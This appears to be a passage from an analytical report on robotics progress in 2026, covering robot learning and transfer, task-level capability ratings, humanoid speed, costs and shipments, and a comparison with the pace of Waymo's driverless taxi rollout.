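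Robot data is also harder to reuse. A recording from one arm may not suit another with different joints or a different gripper. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that combining data from many sources doesn't automatically help. The company got good results only after adding labels that described how each task was done, including its speed and quality. These labels let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying their clumsiness.

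Robots also need a lot of data to handle variety within a single task. Google DeepMind needed 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe with 70% success in an easy arrangement. In a messier arrangement, the robot succeeded only 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations.

### What touch and force add

A camera often can't see where a key meets a lock because the robot's fingers are in the way, and it can't directly measure how hard the robot is pushing. A force sensor can detect whether the key is sliding in or has caught on the edge, and a fingertip touch sensor can detect that a glass is starting to slip before it falls. Warehouse robots have to control their grip precisely enough to pick up both a book and a bag of crisps.

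Even so, robots can do more without touch than some experts expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist who set the "Robot Olympics" challenges says he thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone and more demonstrations, but they succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across the challenges. It isn't clear that vision alone is enough to do these tasks reliably.

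Adding touch sensors also makes the data problem worse. Videos of people and recordings from robots without these sensors contain no touch readings, so a company that adopts the sensors has to collect much of its data again.

### Epoch AI's ratings of 14 tasks

The most useful overview of what robots can do is Epoch AI's review from February 2026. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, chose 14 tasks and judged the best robot they could find for each, whatever its shape. They considered only robots that perceive and act without human control, which excludes most factory robots, since those repeat programmed movements. They looked at reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training. They then placed each task on one of five levels:

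- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but with severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled conditions.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world within a limited area or range of conditions.
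- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, safely and at a proven profit or saving.

| Task | Level, February 2026 | Main evidence or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrial** | | |
| Picking and placing varied items | Production deployment | In use in real warehouses |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95% accurate in an hour-long demonstration |
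| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots had used only easily reached ports |
| Inserting small objects such as keys | Significant limits in lab | No transfer to new locks or objects |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positioned planks, and a person drove the screws |
| **Household** | | |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items |
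| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Worked in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot had done the whole job |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had closed the bag |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | People still peeled and cut the ingredients |
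| **Navigation** | | |
| Moving around underwater | Production deployment | Commercial use for several years |
| Delivering food | Pilot deployment | Small zones in a few cities |
| Taking a person through a building | Pilot deployment | No single robot had done every part |

Robots had performed all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but only one of the 11 tasks that mainly involve handling objects. Navigation tolerates larger errors, so a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course, but an error that large would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Navigation also doesn't require the robot to manage contact forces, so skills learned in simulation transfer better to the real world.

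### Warehouse picking, keys and furniture

Robots succeeded at warehouse picking because companies could make the job easier. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and puts them into compartments. It handles rigid items such as bottles and fragile ones such as a bag of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people, can move only a little, and calls for help in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee must first move it into place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%.

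At 300 picks an hour, a robot that is 99% reliable fails three times an hour, while one that is 99.9% reliable fails about once every three hours, so one person could look after far more of the more reliable robots. Both figures come from interviews, so nobody outside the companies knows which is closer to the truth.

Robots were worse at inserting keys than at running a warehouse station, which is a much larger job. Physical Intelligence's robot opened a lockbox and a door, taking about five times as long as a person. It turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. The 52% success rate is an average for all the Olympic tasks, so the rate for keys could be higher or lower. A robot that always opens the same lock has little commercial value, because a simple purpose-built machine could do that better.

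Robots had barely started to assemble furniture. The best example was a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that positioned one type of plank so that a person could screw it in place. The last plank had special handles because the robot could not otherwise grip it well. A complete dressing table would also require tools, brackets, parts of many shapes and a long plan in which each mistake affects the next step. A robot that got each of 50 steps right 99% of the time but couldn't correct its mistakes would finish only about 60% of the tables.

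These cases support Rivière and Denain's main finding that transfer separates demonstrations from useful work. Few robots had shown transfer, and the best examples came from Physical Intelligence. Its π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. An earlier model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar homes almost as well as a model trained in those homes.

Lack of transfer matters less when the work never changes. DYNA Robotics' machines folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed inspection. The Chinese battery company CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs. A home robot, however, would need to handle new objects, such as newly bought pans, without retraining.

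The ratings partly depend on how Rivière and Denain defined the tasks. Cooking, for instance, includes learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, which no robot had attempted. The top two levels also require use outside the laboratory, so they measure adoption as well as ability. Package sorting stayed at the third level because Rivière and Denain knew of no commercial uses, although they thought the robot was probably good enough for some.

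### Does broad training beat training for one task?

Robot foundation models rest on the assumption that training on many tasks improves performance on each one. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is the most careful test of this assumption. The team trained a model on about 1,700 hours of data, including more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and public recordings, and compared it with models each trained from scratch on a single task.

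The comparison used about 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. Evaluators ran the models in random order from matching starting positions and did not know which one was controlling the robot. Most robot demonstrations have none of these safeguards. The team tried to choose tasks that the models would complete about half the time, since very easy or very hard tasks would hide the differences between models.

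The broadly trained model did better overall, provided that it also got extra training on the task in question:

- On tasks from its broad training, it was at least as good as the specialists on all three real tasks and 15 of 16 simulated ones.
- It was clearly better on only three of the 16 simulated tasks under normal conditions, but on ten when the team changed the conditions.
- It learned to set a breakfast table better from 15% of the demonstrations than the specialist did from all of them.
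- In simulation, it needed less than 30% of the usual data to match the specialists on new, complex tasks.

The second result matters most for transfer because it shows that broad training helps more when conditions are unfamiliar. But success rates still fell for most tasks when conditions changed. In simulation, the broad model without extra training did only about as well as the specialists, and on real robots it often did worse. The team later found a data-processing error that may have contributed to this.

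In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials, although the same model had done much better before its extra training. On the complex new tasks, the models succeeded so rarely that the team often had to compare them by how many steps they completed. Broad training made new tasks easier to learn, but the robot still couldn't start a new job without further training.

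### Results since the review

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, came closer to that. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers could then use those instructions to teach it to work alone, without new remote-control demonstrations. When they searched its training data for air fryers, they found only two home recordings of a robot handling one, along with some public data from a different robot.

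The same model folded laundry with a pair of large industrial arms, although it had no data of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded as often as human operators who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots remotely but were using those arms for the first time. This is good evidence of transfer from one robot to another, though the model, like the operators, had already learned to fold laundry.

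Generalist AI went further in August with GEN-1.5. A person demonstrates a task for 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot tries it immediately, with no change to the model's weights. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, including twisting the lid off a jar. Ten small updates to the weights, based on five minutes of data per task, raised the average to 83%. Bai (2026) reports in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi* that the company had not trained the model to learn from examples and can't fully explain why it does.

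The tasks were short and simple, and Generalist AI tested its own model. Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva* reports that Wired journalists saw inconsistent results, and that the company agreed that skills learned from one demonstration were less reliable than trained ones.

Google DeepMind published less flattering figures for Gemini Robotics 2 in July. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the results of its tests.

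| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid, Inspire hands | Picking objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking objects from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Closing a trash bag | 44% |
| | Closing a zip-lock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
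| Franka arms with grippers | Precision insertion | 89.6% |
| | Gathering a set of tools | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The two light bulb results show how uneven these skills are. Both tasks involve turning a bulb, but screwing it in also requires lining up the thread. The humanoid probably struggles with the floor because it has to bend and keep its balance while reaching. Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November and described it as more dexterous and reliable, so these figures may be out of date.

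Sunday, a startup that makes a home robot called Memo, reported much higher reliability on a single task. According to Import AI, Memo folded 778 garments of nine types with a 99.1% success rate, or about seven failures. The rate was above 90% for blouses, which are harder to fold. Sunday claims that improvements made with a little data from its own premises carried over to homes that were new to the robot.

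Skild AI instead trains its models in huge numbers of simulations with many kinds of robot body. Its robots can keep moving with a jammed motor or a missing limb. The company has also shown a robot putting earphones in their case, but hasn't shown it doing the same with other objects, so there is clearer evidence that its models can adapt to new bodies than to new tasks.

### Why independent tests are rare

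Almost all of these figures come from the companies, which choose the tasks and can practise them. Independent results look much worse. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's latest AI Index. That figure predates the summer's models and covers a wide range of chores, while Memo's 99.1% is for a single chore.

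Testing a robot is expensive because somebody has to own one and put the objects back after every attempt. RoboArena shares this work among volunteers, who compare two models at a time and report which did better. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* compares this method to chess ratings, which let testers rank many models without trying every one on every task. But a rating shows only which model is better. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 200 points above another wins about three comparisons in four, even if both fail most tasks.

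Some teams that volunteered to evaluate models for RoboArena often didn't finish their assigned comparisons, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, which discusses this as a form of cheating. If a team abandoned the comparisons its own model was losing, the model's rating would rise without the robot improving.

### Which ratings would change

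Folding basic laundry has the best case for a higher rating. It would move from "validated in the lab" to "pilot deployment" if Sunday put its Memo robot in family homes in autumn 2026, as planned. Commercial towel folding was already close to qualifying, but Rivière and Denain required robots to fold a wider range of clothes.

Most other ratings would stay the same, although some of the gaps behind them have narrowed. Robots have now tried closing a trash bag, but a 44% success rate is too low to move the whole task up a level. The 89.6% success rate for precision insertion would be enough to move that task to "validated in the lab" if the robot achieved it with new objects. The rating shouldn't change yet because the published figure doesn't show that.

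Cooking is harder to judge. The air fryer and the one-demonstration tasks suggest that robots are starting to learn new procedures with a little help, an ability Rivière and Denain found missing. But cooking a sweet potato is still much simpler than making pasta, salad and a sandwich, so I would be inclined to move cooking up one level only after a robot had learned a new recipe. None of these results would change the rating for furniture.

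### Will more data bring transfer?

Companies such as Generalist AI expect robots to follow the path of language models, which began to handle unfamiliar tasks as their training data and size grew. The Toyota results give this some support, because the model completed steadily more of the steps in new tasks as the team broadened its initial training in stages. Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that Generalist AI raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99% between its first two models, as its data passed half a million hours. The ability to learn a task from one demonstration followed four months later. Ted Xiao, who worked on Google's robot models, called that ability a "holy grail" of robotics and said it reminded him of first using GPT-3.

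Sceptics reply that data alone won't be enough. Roboticist Brad Porter warns that collecting huge amounts of it without a mature model design could be expensive and ineffective, according to BestHub's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning*. Physical Intelligence's experience partly supports him, since its mixed data helped only after researchers changed how they labelled it. Patel's view that robots lack the right learning algorithm also suggests that more data won't be enough.

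GEN-1.5 may be good at recognising which familiar skill to use and still be poor at learning an unfamiliar one. Generalist AI itself compares a demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. The model's training data came from homes, warehouses and factories, and probably included many lids and zips.

Customers' experience shows how much adaptation robots still need. In October, Physical Intelligence opened a waiting list for companies that want to use its models on their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). These companies collect demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use its failures to decide what to collect next. After four days of this, one company, Almond, had a robot smoothing the rough edges of spacers, small parts it uses to build the same kind of robot. That is impressively fast, but a new employee would expect to learn the job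 in minutes.

Such customers could eventually solve the data shortage. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record half a million hours in 25 days. But most of those hours would show the same few jobs, and folding more towels teaches a robot very little about cooking. Companies may therefore have to keep paying for more varied data.

Much depends on how quickly failures fall as data grows. For language models, error often follows a power law, which for robots would be

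failure rate = c × D^(−a)

where D is the amount of varied data, c is a constant and a sets how fast failures fall. GEN-1.5 failed 41% of the time after one demonstration. If ten times as much data cut failures to a tenth (a = 1), reaching 1% would take about 20 million hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $1 billion, which large AI companies could afford. If ten times as much data only halved failures (a = 0.3), it would take more than 100 billion hours and cost over $5 trillion. Nobody has published a good estimate of a for unfamiliar tasks on real robots.

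An independent laboratory could measure it if a company supplied three versions of one model, trained by the same method on 50,000, 150,000 and 500,000 hours of data. The laboratory would choose 100 tasks with new objects in new rooms, search the training data for close matches, and give each version one demonstration per task. Each version would then make 50 blind attempts at each task, for a total of 15,000 trials, about eight times as many as Toyota ran with real robots.

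If failure rates fell steeply even on the tasks least like the training data, more data would probably enable robots to transfer their skills to unfamiliar tasks. If the rates fell only on tasks that closely match the training data, or levelled off well above 1%, robots would need a better way to learn.

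## What robots do in workplaces, at what speed and cost

A robot that completes a task 99% of the time can still be a poor substitute for a worker if it takes three times as long or is idle most of the day. In 2026, robot makers and their customers began publishing figures on speed and working hours. Most of these figures are for humanoids, which have two arms and a roughly human shape, though some move on wheels.

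### How fast humanoids work

In January 2026, the Chinese manufacturer UBTech estimated that its Walker S2 robot was 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker, according to Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The figure is fairly credible because UBTech has no reason to understate the robot's productivity. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about 15 of Leju Robotics' Kuavo robots loading parts into machines in a workshop at the bearing maker ZhaoFeng. The other figures in the table come from 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026) and Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

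| Robot | Job | Speed relative to a person | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aitu's garment robot | Loading and positioning fabric | 20–30% | The maker |
| UBTech Walker S2 | Moving parts, stacking boxes | 30–50% | The maker |
| Leju Kuavo | Loading bearing parts | 38–43% (35–40 seconds against 15) | Not stated |
| Robotera M7 | Sorting parcels | Over 85% | The maker |
| PIABOT G2 | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | Up to 140% (12.9 seconds against 18) | Not stated |

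None of these reports names an independent tester. The G2's 12.9 seconds is also its best time, on one short movement repeated at a fixed station. The G2's maker says the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in a trial at an electronics manufacturer. A run that long would be unlikely if the robot failed more than about once in 760 attempts, so the G2 may be very reliable at that one task.

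Fixed robotic arms can have cycle times as short as 10 seconds, which is faster than both the Kuavo and the skilled worker. Small and medium-sized manufacturers still have a reason to try humanoids, because these companies change products often and can't easily adapt an arm each time. City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to do wiring, welding or painting in car factories for at least another eight years.

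Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a plant in South Carolina. Each load consisted of three parts, so a load took about 150 seconds on average, compared with a target of 84 seconds. The average includes any time the robots spent waiting for the production line, so they may have worked faster than this. Figure also aimed for over 99% accuracy and no human interventions per shift, but it did not publish results for either.

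The trial lasted 11 months and used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). If the robots shared the hours equally, each worked about 12 weeks' worth of ten-hour shifts. BMW later tried Figure's robots on another job at the same plant, moving components into trolleys. In August 2026 a BMW logistics manager said the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*.

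### How much work a slow robot can replace

A robot can make up for low speed by working longer hours. Let v be its speed relative to a person, h the hours it works each day, and m the hours people spend each day helping it. Then

workers replaced = (v × h − m) / 8

A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day replaces one eight-hour worker, if nobody has to help it. The Kuavo works at about that speed, at 96 loads an hour, and succeeds just over 98% of the time, so it could fail almost twice an hour. If a person takes two minutes to deal with each failure, the robot replaces 0.84 of a worker. At ten minutes per failure it replaces only 0.2 of a worker, and at 12.5 minutes it saves no labour.

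ZhaoFeng's robots did far less than this in their first year. They ran for about 1,000 hours and handled about 60,000 parts, or one part every 60 seconds. A worker taking 15 seconds a part could have handled all 60,000 in 250 hours, about six working weeks. Divided among 15 robots, the 1,000 hours comes to 67 hours each, or 11 minutes a day. If the totals are instead for each robot, each one worked about half of a normal 2,000-hour year.

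The robots probably spent part of the year training, since they needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. Other factories have had similar interruptions. 潮新闻 describes robots at a Zeekr car factory that went back to the laboratory for adjustment after training on the factory floor.

### What the work costs

The most detailed public price figures come from Agility Robotics, a US company that disclosed its accounts before a planned stock-market listing. Its Digit robot carries plastic boxes in warehouses and factories. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives the next version's rental price as about $8,500 a month, plus $25,000 for setup.

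Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, estimates that a US warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including benefits or agency fees. A rented Digit costs about $49 an hour on a single shift. If it works as fast as a person, it matches the worker's cost at 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts. At 40% of human speed, it would need over 800 hours a month to match that cost, but a month has only about 730. UBTech hopes its robots will reach 80% of human efficiency in 2027. A Digit that worked at that speed for 20 hours every day would cost about $17 for each hour of human work it replaced, not counting any help it needed.

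Buying and maintaining a Digit should cost about $400,000 over five years, or $6,700 a month. Sankar doubts that the robots will last that long, because Agility wrote off $2.8 million of equipment in 2025, probably including older robots. If a Digit lasted only three years, it would cost about $9,100 a month.

Falling production costs could help more than higher speed. Agility expects the parts for one robot to fall from $150,000 to $30,000 once it makes 10,000 a year. With Agility's estimates for installation and service, each robot would cost $120,000 over five years, or $2,000 a month, before profit. At that price, a robot working at 40% of human speed could still cost much less than a US worker. But Agility would first have to sell thousands of robots that cost more to make. In 2025 it had revenue of $1.8 million, nearly two thirds of it from its own investors, and an operating loss of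 $140 million.

Aitu estimates that its garment robot could pay for itself in 18 months. At a quarter of human speed, a robot running 20 hours a day does five hours of a person's work. For it to pay for itself in 18 months, the robot and its upkeep could cost no more than about 11 months of a worker's pay. A cheap robot might meet that limit, but only if it needed few repairs and was rarely idle.

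### How many robots do paid work

Humanoid makers shipped about 18,500 robots in 2025 and close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000 for the same six months and forecasts more than 50,000 for the whole year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports 19,100 for the half-year and forecasts 60,000 for the year.

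These sources disagree much more about how the robots are used. In 2025 the largest share went to entertainment and commercial performances, according to CGTN (2026). IDC estimates that about 30% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went into real-world work, up from 16% in 2025. That would be about 7,500 robots. Counterpoint Research puts manufacturing at 13% and logistics at 5%, or about 4,000 robots together, with another 19% in customer service and guiding visitors. TechNode reports that over 70% went to "industrial and commercial" uses, a category that may include robots rented out as entertainers.

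Many robots in workplaces are still on trial. Wang (2026) estimates in *Humanoid robot production surges* that only about 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world use. Most of these deployments were small trials that depended on government subsidies, strategic investments or supply-chain partnerships. China's government also has a programme to build the capacity to deploy 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. The number of robots working for customers who would pay full price without such support is therefore probably well below 7,500.

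Wang also expects people to keep controlling robots remotely for some tasks. Remote control can keep a worker away from danger or move the job to a country with lower wages, but it doesn't automate the job.

### Company targets and results

In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would probably build several thousand Optimus humanoids that year and that they would be doing useful work by year's end. IDC's data for 2025 still listed Optimus as being in internal testing, according to FutureFive. Tesla started making Optimus on a high-volume production line in October 2026, but Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the company disclosed neither the number built nor a price.

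The first of these robots will practise tasks and collect training data. Tesla plans to deliver Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, when Musk hopes to be making 20,000 a week. Large-scale useful work is therefore about two years behind his 2025 forecast.

UBTech delivered 500 humanoids in 2025 and aimed to produce 10,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research's figures imply that it shipped just under 1,000 in the first half. UBTech has since raised its forecast for the Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000, so demand seems higher than it expected, even if total production falls short of 10,000.

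The Chinese carmaker BYD planned to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories in 2026. 20,000 would be nearly as many as all manufacturers shipped in the first half of that year. BYD was not among the five largest shippers in those six months, and the fifth shipped only 650, but robots that a company builds for itself may not count as shipments.

Figure shipped only tens of robots in 2025. 1X began taking orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025 at $20,000 each and promised the first deliveries for 2026. Crowe points out that neither company has published its accounts, so outsiders can't easily check their progress.

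### Hands, batteries and wear

Hands are probably the hardest part of a robot to build because they need many motors, cables and sensors in a small space. Tesla considers them the most difficult part of Optimus, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. UBTech's Walker S2 needs a person to change its hands or tools between some tasks. ZhaoFeng's robots can reliably grasp parts with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres, a narrow range for a machine meant to be versatile. At BMW, the forearm of Figure's robot failed more often than any other part, which Figure attributes to the tight space, complex movements and heat. Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of its next model.

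Batteries limit how many hours a robot can work. To work 20 hours a day, a robot can spend at most one hour charging for every five it works. UBTech's demonstration robots can swap their own batteries, which avoids most of the delay if the factory has enough spare batteries.

Nobody knows whether a humanoid can work twenty hours a day for five years, a total of 36,500 hours. All of Agility's Digit robots together had logged about 65,000 hours by September 2026, less than two robots would work on that schedule. Musk says Tesla still has to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a short period of use, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*.

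Parts could also be hard to get in the United States. IDC's *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026) describes a rule from July 2026 that blocks certification of new foreign-made mobile robots. American manufacturers may gain from less competition, but most of their motors, batteries and rare-earth materials still come from China. IDC expects the rule to hurt humanoids more than any other kind of robot it tracks.

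### Robots made each year and people at work

IDC expects annual humanoid shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030, up from the 510,000 it forecast in April in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). If production stayed at 750,000 a year and each robot lasted five years, 3.75 million would eventually be in use. Dingel and Neiman found that roughly 40% of workers in the richest countries could work remotely. Even if that share applied to all of the world's 3.6 billion or so workers, more than two billion could not work remotely. If each robot replaced one of them, the robots would do less than 0.2% of the group's work.

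Tesla's long-term goals are much larger, at one million robots a year in California and ten million in Texas. That output would eventually sustain 55 million robots. If each replaced one person, they could replace about half of the world's garment workers, whom Aitu's chief executive puts at over 100 million, but under 3% of all physical workers. If each worked at full human speed for 20 hours a day, it could replace two and a half people, but that would raise the share of physical workers replaced to only about 6%.

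Machines without a human shape could do much of this work. Ben Armstrong, who runs an industrial research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. Robots can therefore do more physical work than one would estimate from the number of humanoids, especially in factories and warehouses that companies can redesign around simpler machines.

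### How long driverless taxis took

Driverless taxis show how long a working demonstration can take to become a widely available service. In October 2015, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, gave a blind passenger a ride on public roads in Austin with nobody at the wheel. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By May 2024, almost nine years after the Austin ride, it was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, and in early 2026 it reported over 500,000, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

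Waymo now operates in 15 markets, and in October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The service is still small compared with the driving people do for a living. If a full-time taxi driver completes 80 rides a week, 500,000 rides a week is the work of about 6,000 drivers. Waymo could also use its cars more efficiently, since they carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

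Waymo needed a lot of driving experience to establish that its cars were safe, and even then they were not prepared for every unusual situation. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Waymo's own data show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. In November, California banned the cars from freeways after several entered a construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in every market, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

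Humanoid robots have much less experience than self-driving cars. At an average of 15 miles an hour, Waymo's cars had driven for about 18 million hours, almost 280 times as long as all of Agility's robots combined had worked.

Digit has been in commercial use for nearly three years. Its start is roughly comparable to either Waymo's first ride in 2015 or its public launch in 2020. If humanoids follow the same schedule, they would reach Waymo's present stage in about 2035 counting from the first ride, or 2030 counting from the public launch. Wang expects large-scale commercial use to take off only after 2032, which falls within that range. Aitu's chief executive thinks fully replacing garment workers will take at least ten years.

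Factories could automate faster than taxis because they can fence off a robot, and a dropped box rarely hurts anyone. But driving is much the same job in every city, whereas a robot that has learned to carry totes still can't sew a collar. The pace of taxi automation is therefore a reasonable guide to the first few factory and warehouse jobs, but probably too optimistic for physical work as a whole.

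### The deployment figure to watch

The net amount of human work that robots replace is a better measure of progress than shipments, which count a robot in a showroom the same as one on a production line. For each robot, this amount is its working hours multiplied by its speed relative to a person, minus the hours people spend helping it. The total should include only robots used by customers who pay full price, receive no subsidy and have no stake in the manufacturer. Dividing the total by 2,000 gives worker-years.

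By this measure, all the hours Agility had logged by September 2026 come to at most 33 worker-years, even if Digit works as fast as a person and never needs help. The gap in robotics would clearly be closing if robots with general-purpose hands did 100,000 worker-years of work in one year, across several trades, and ten times as much two years later.
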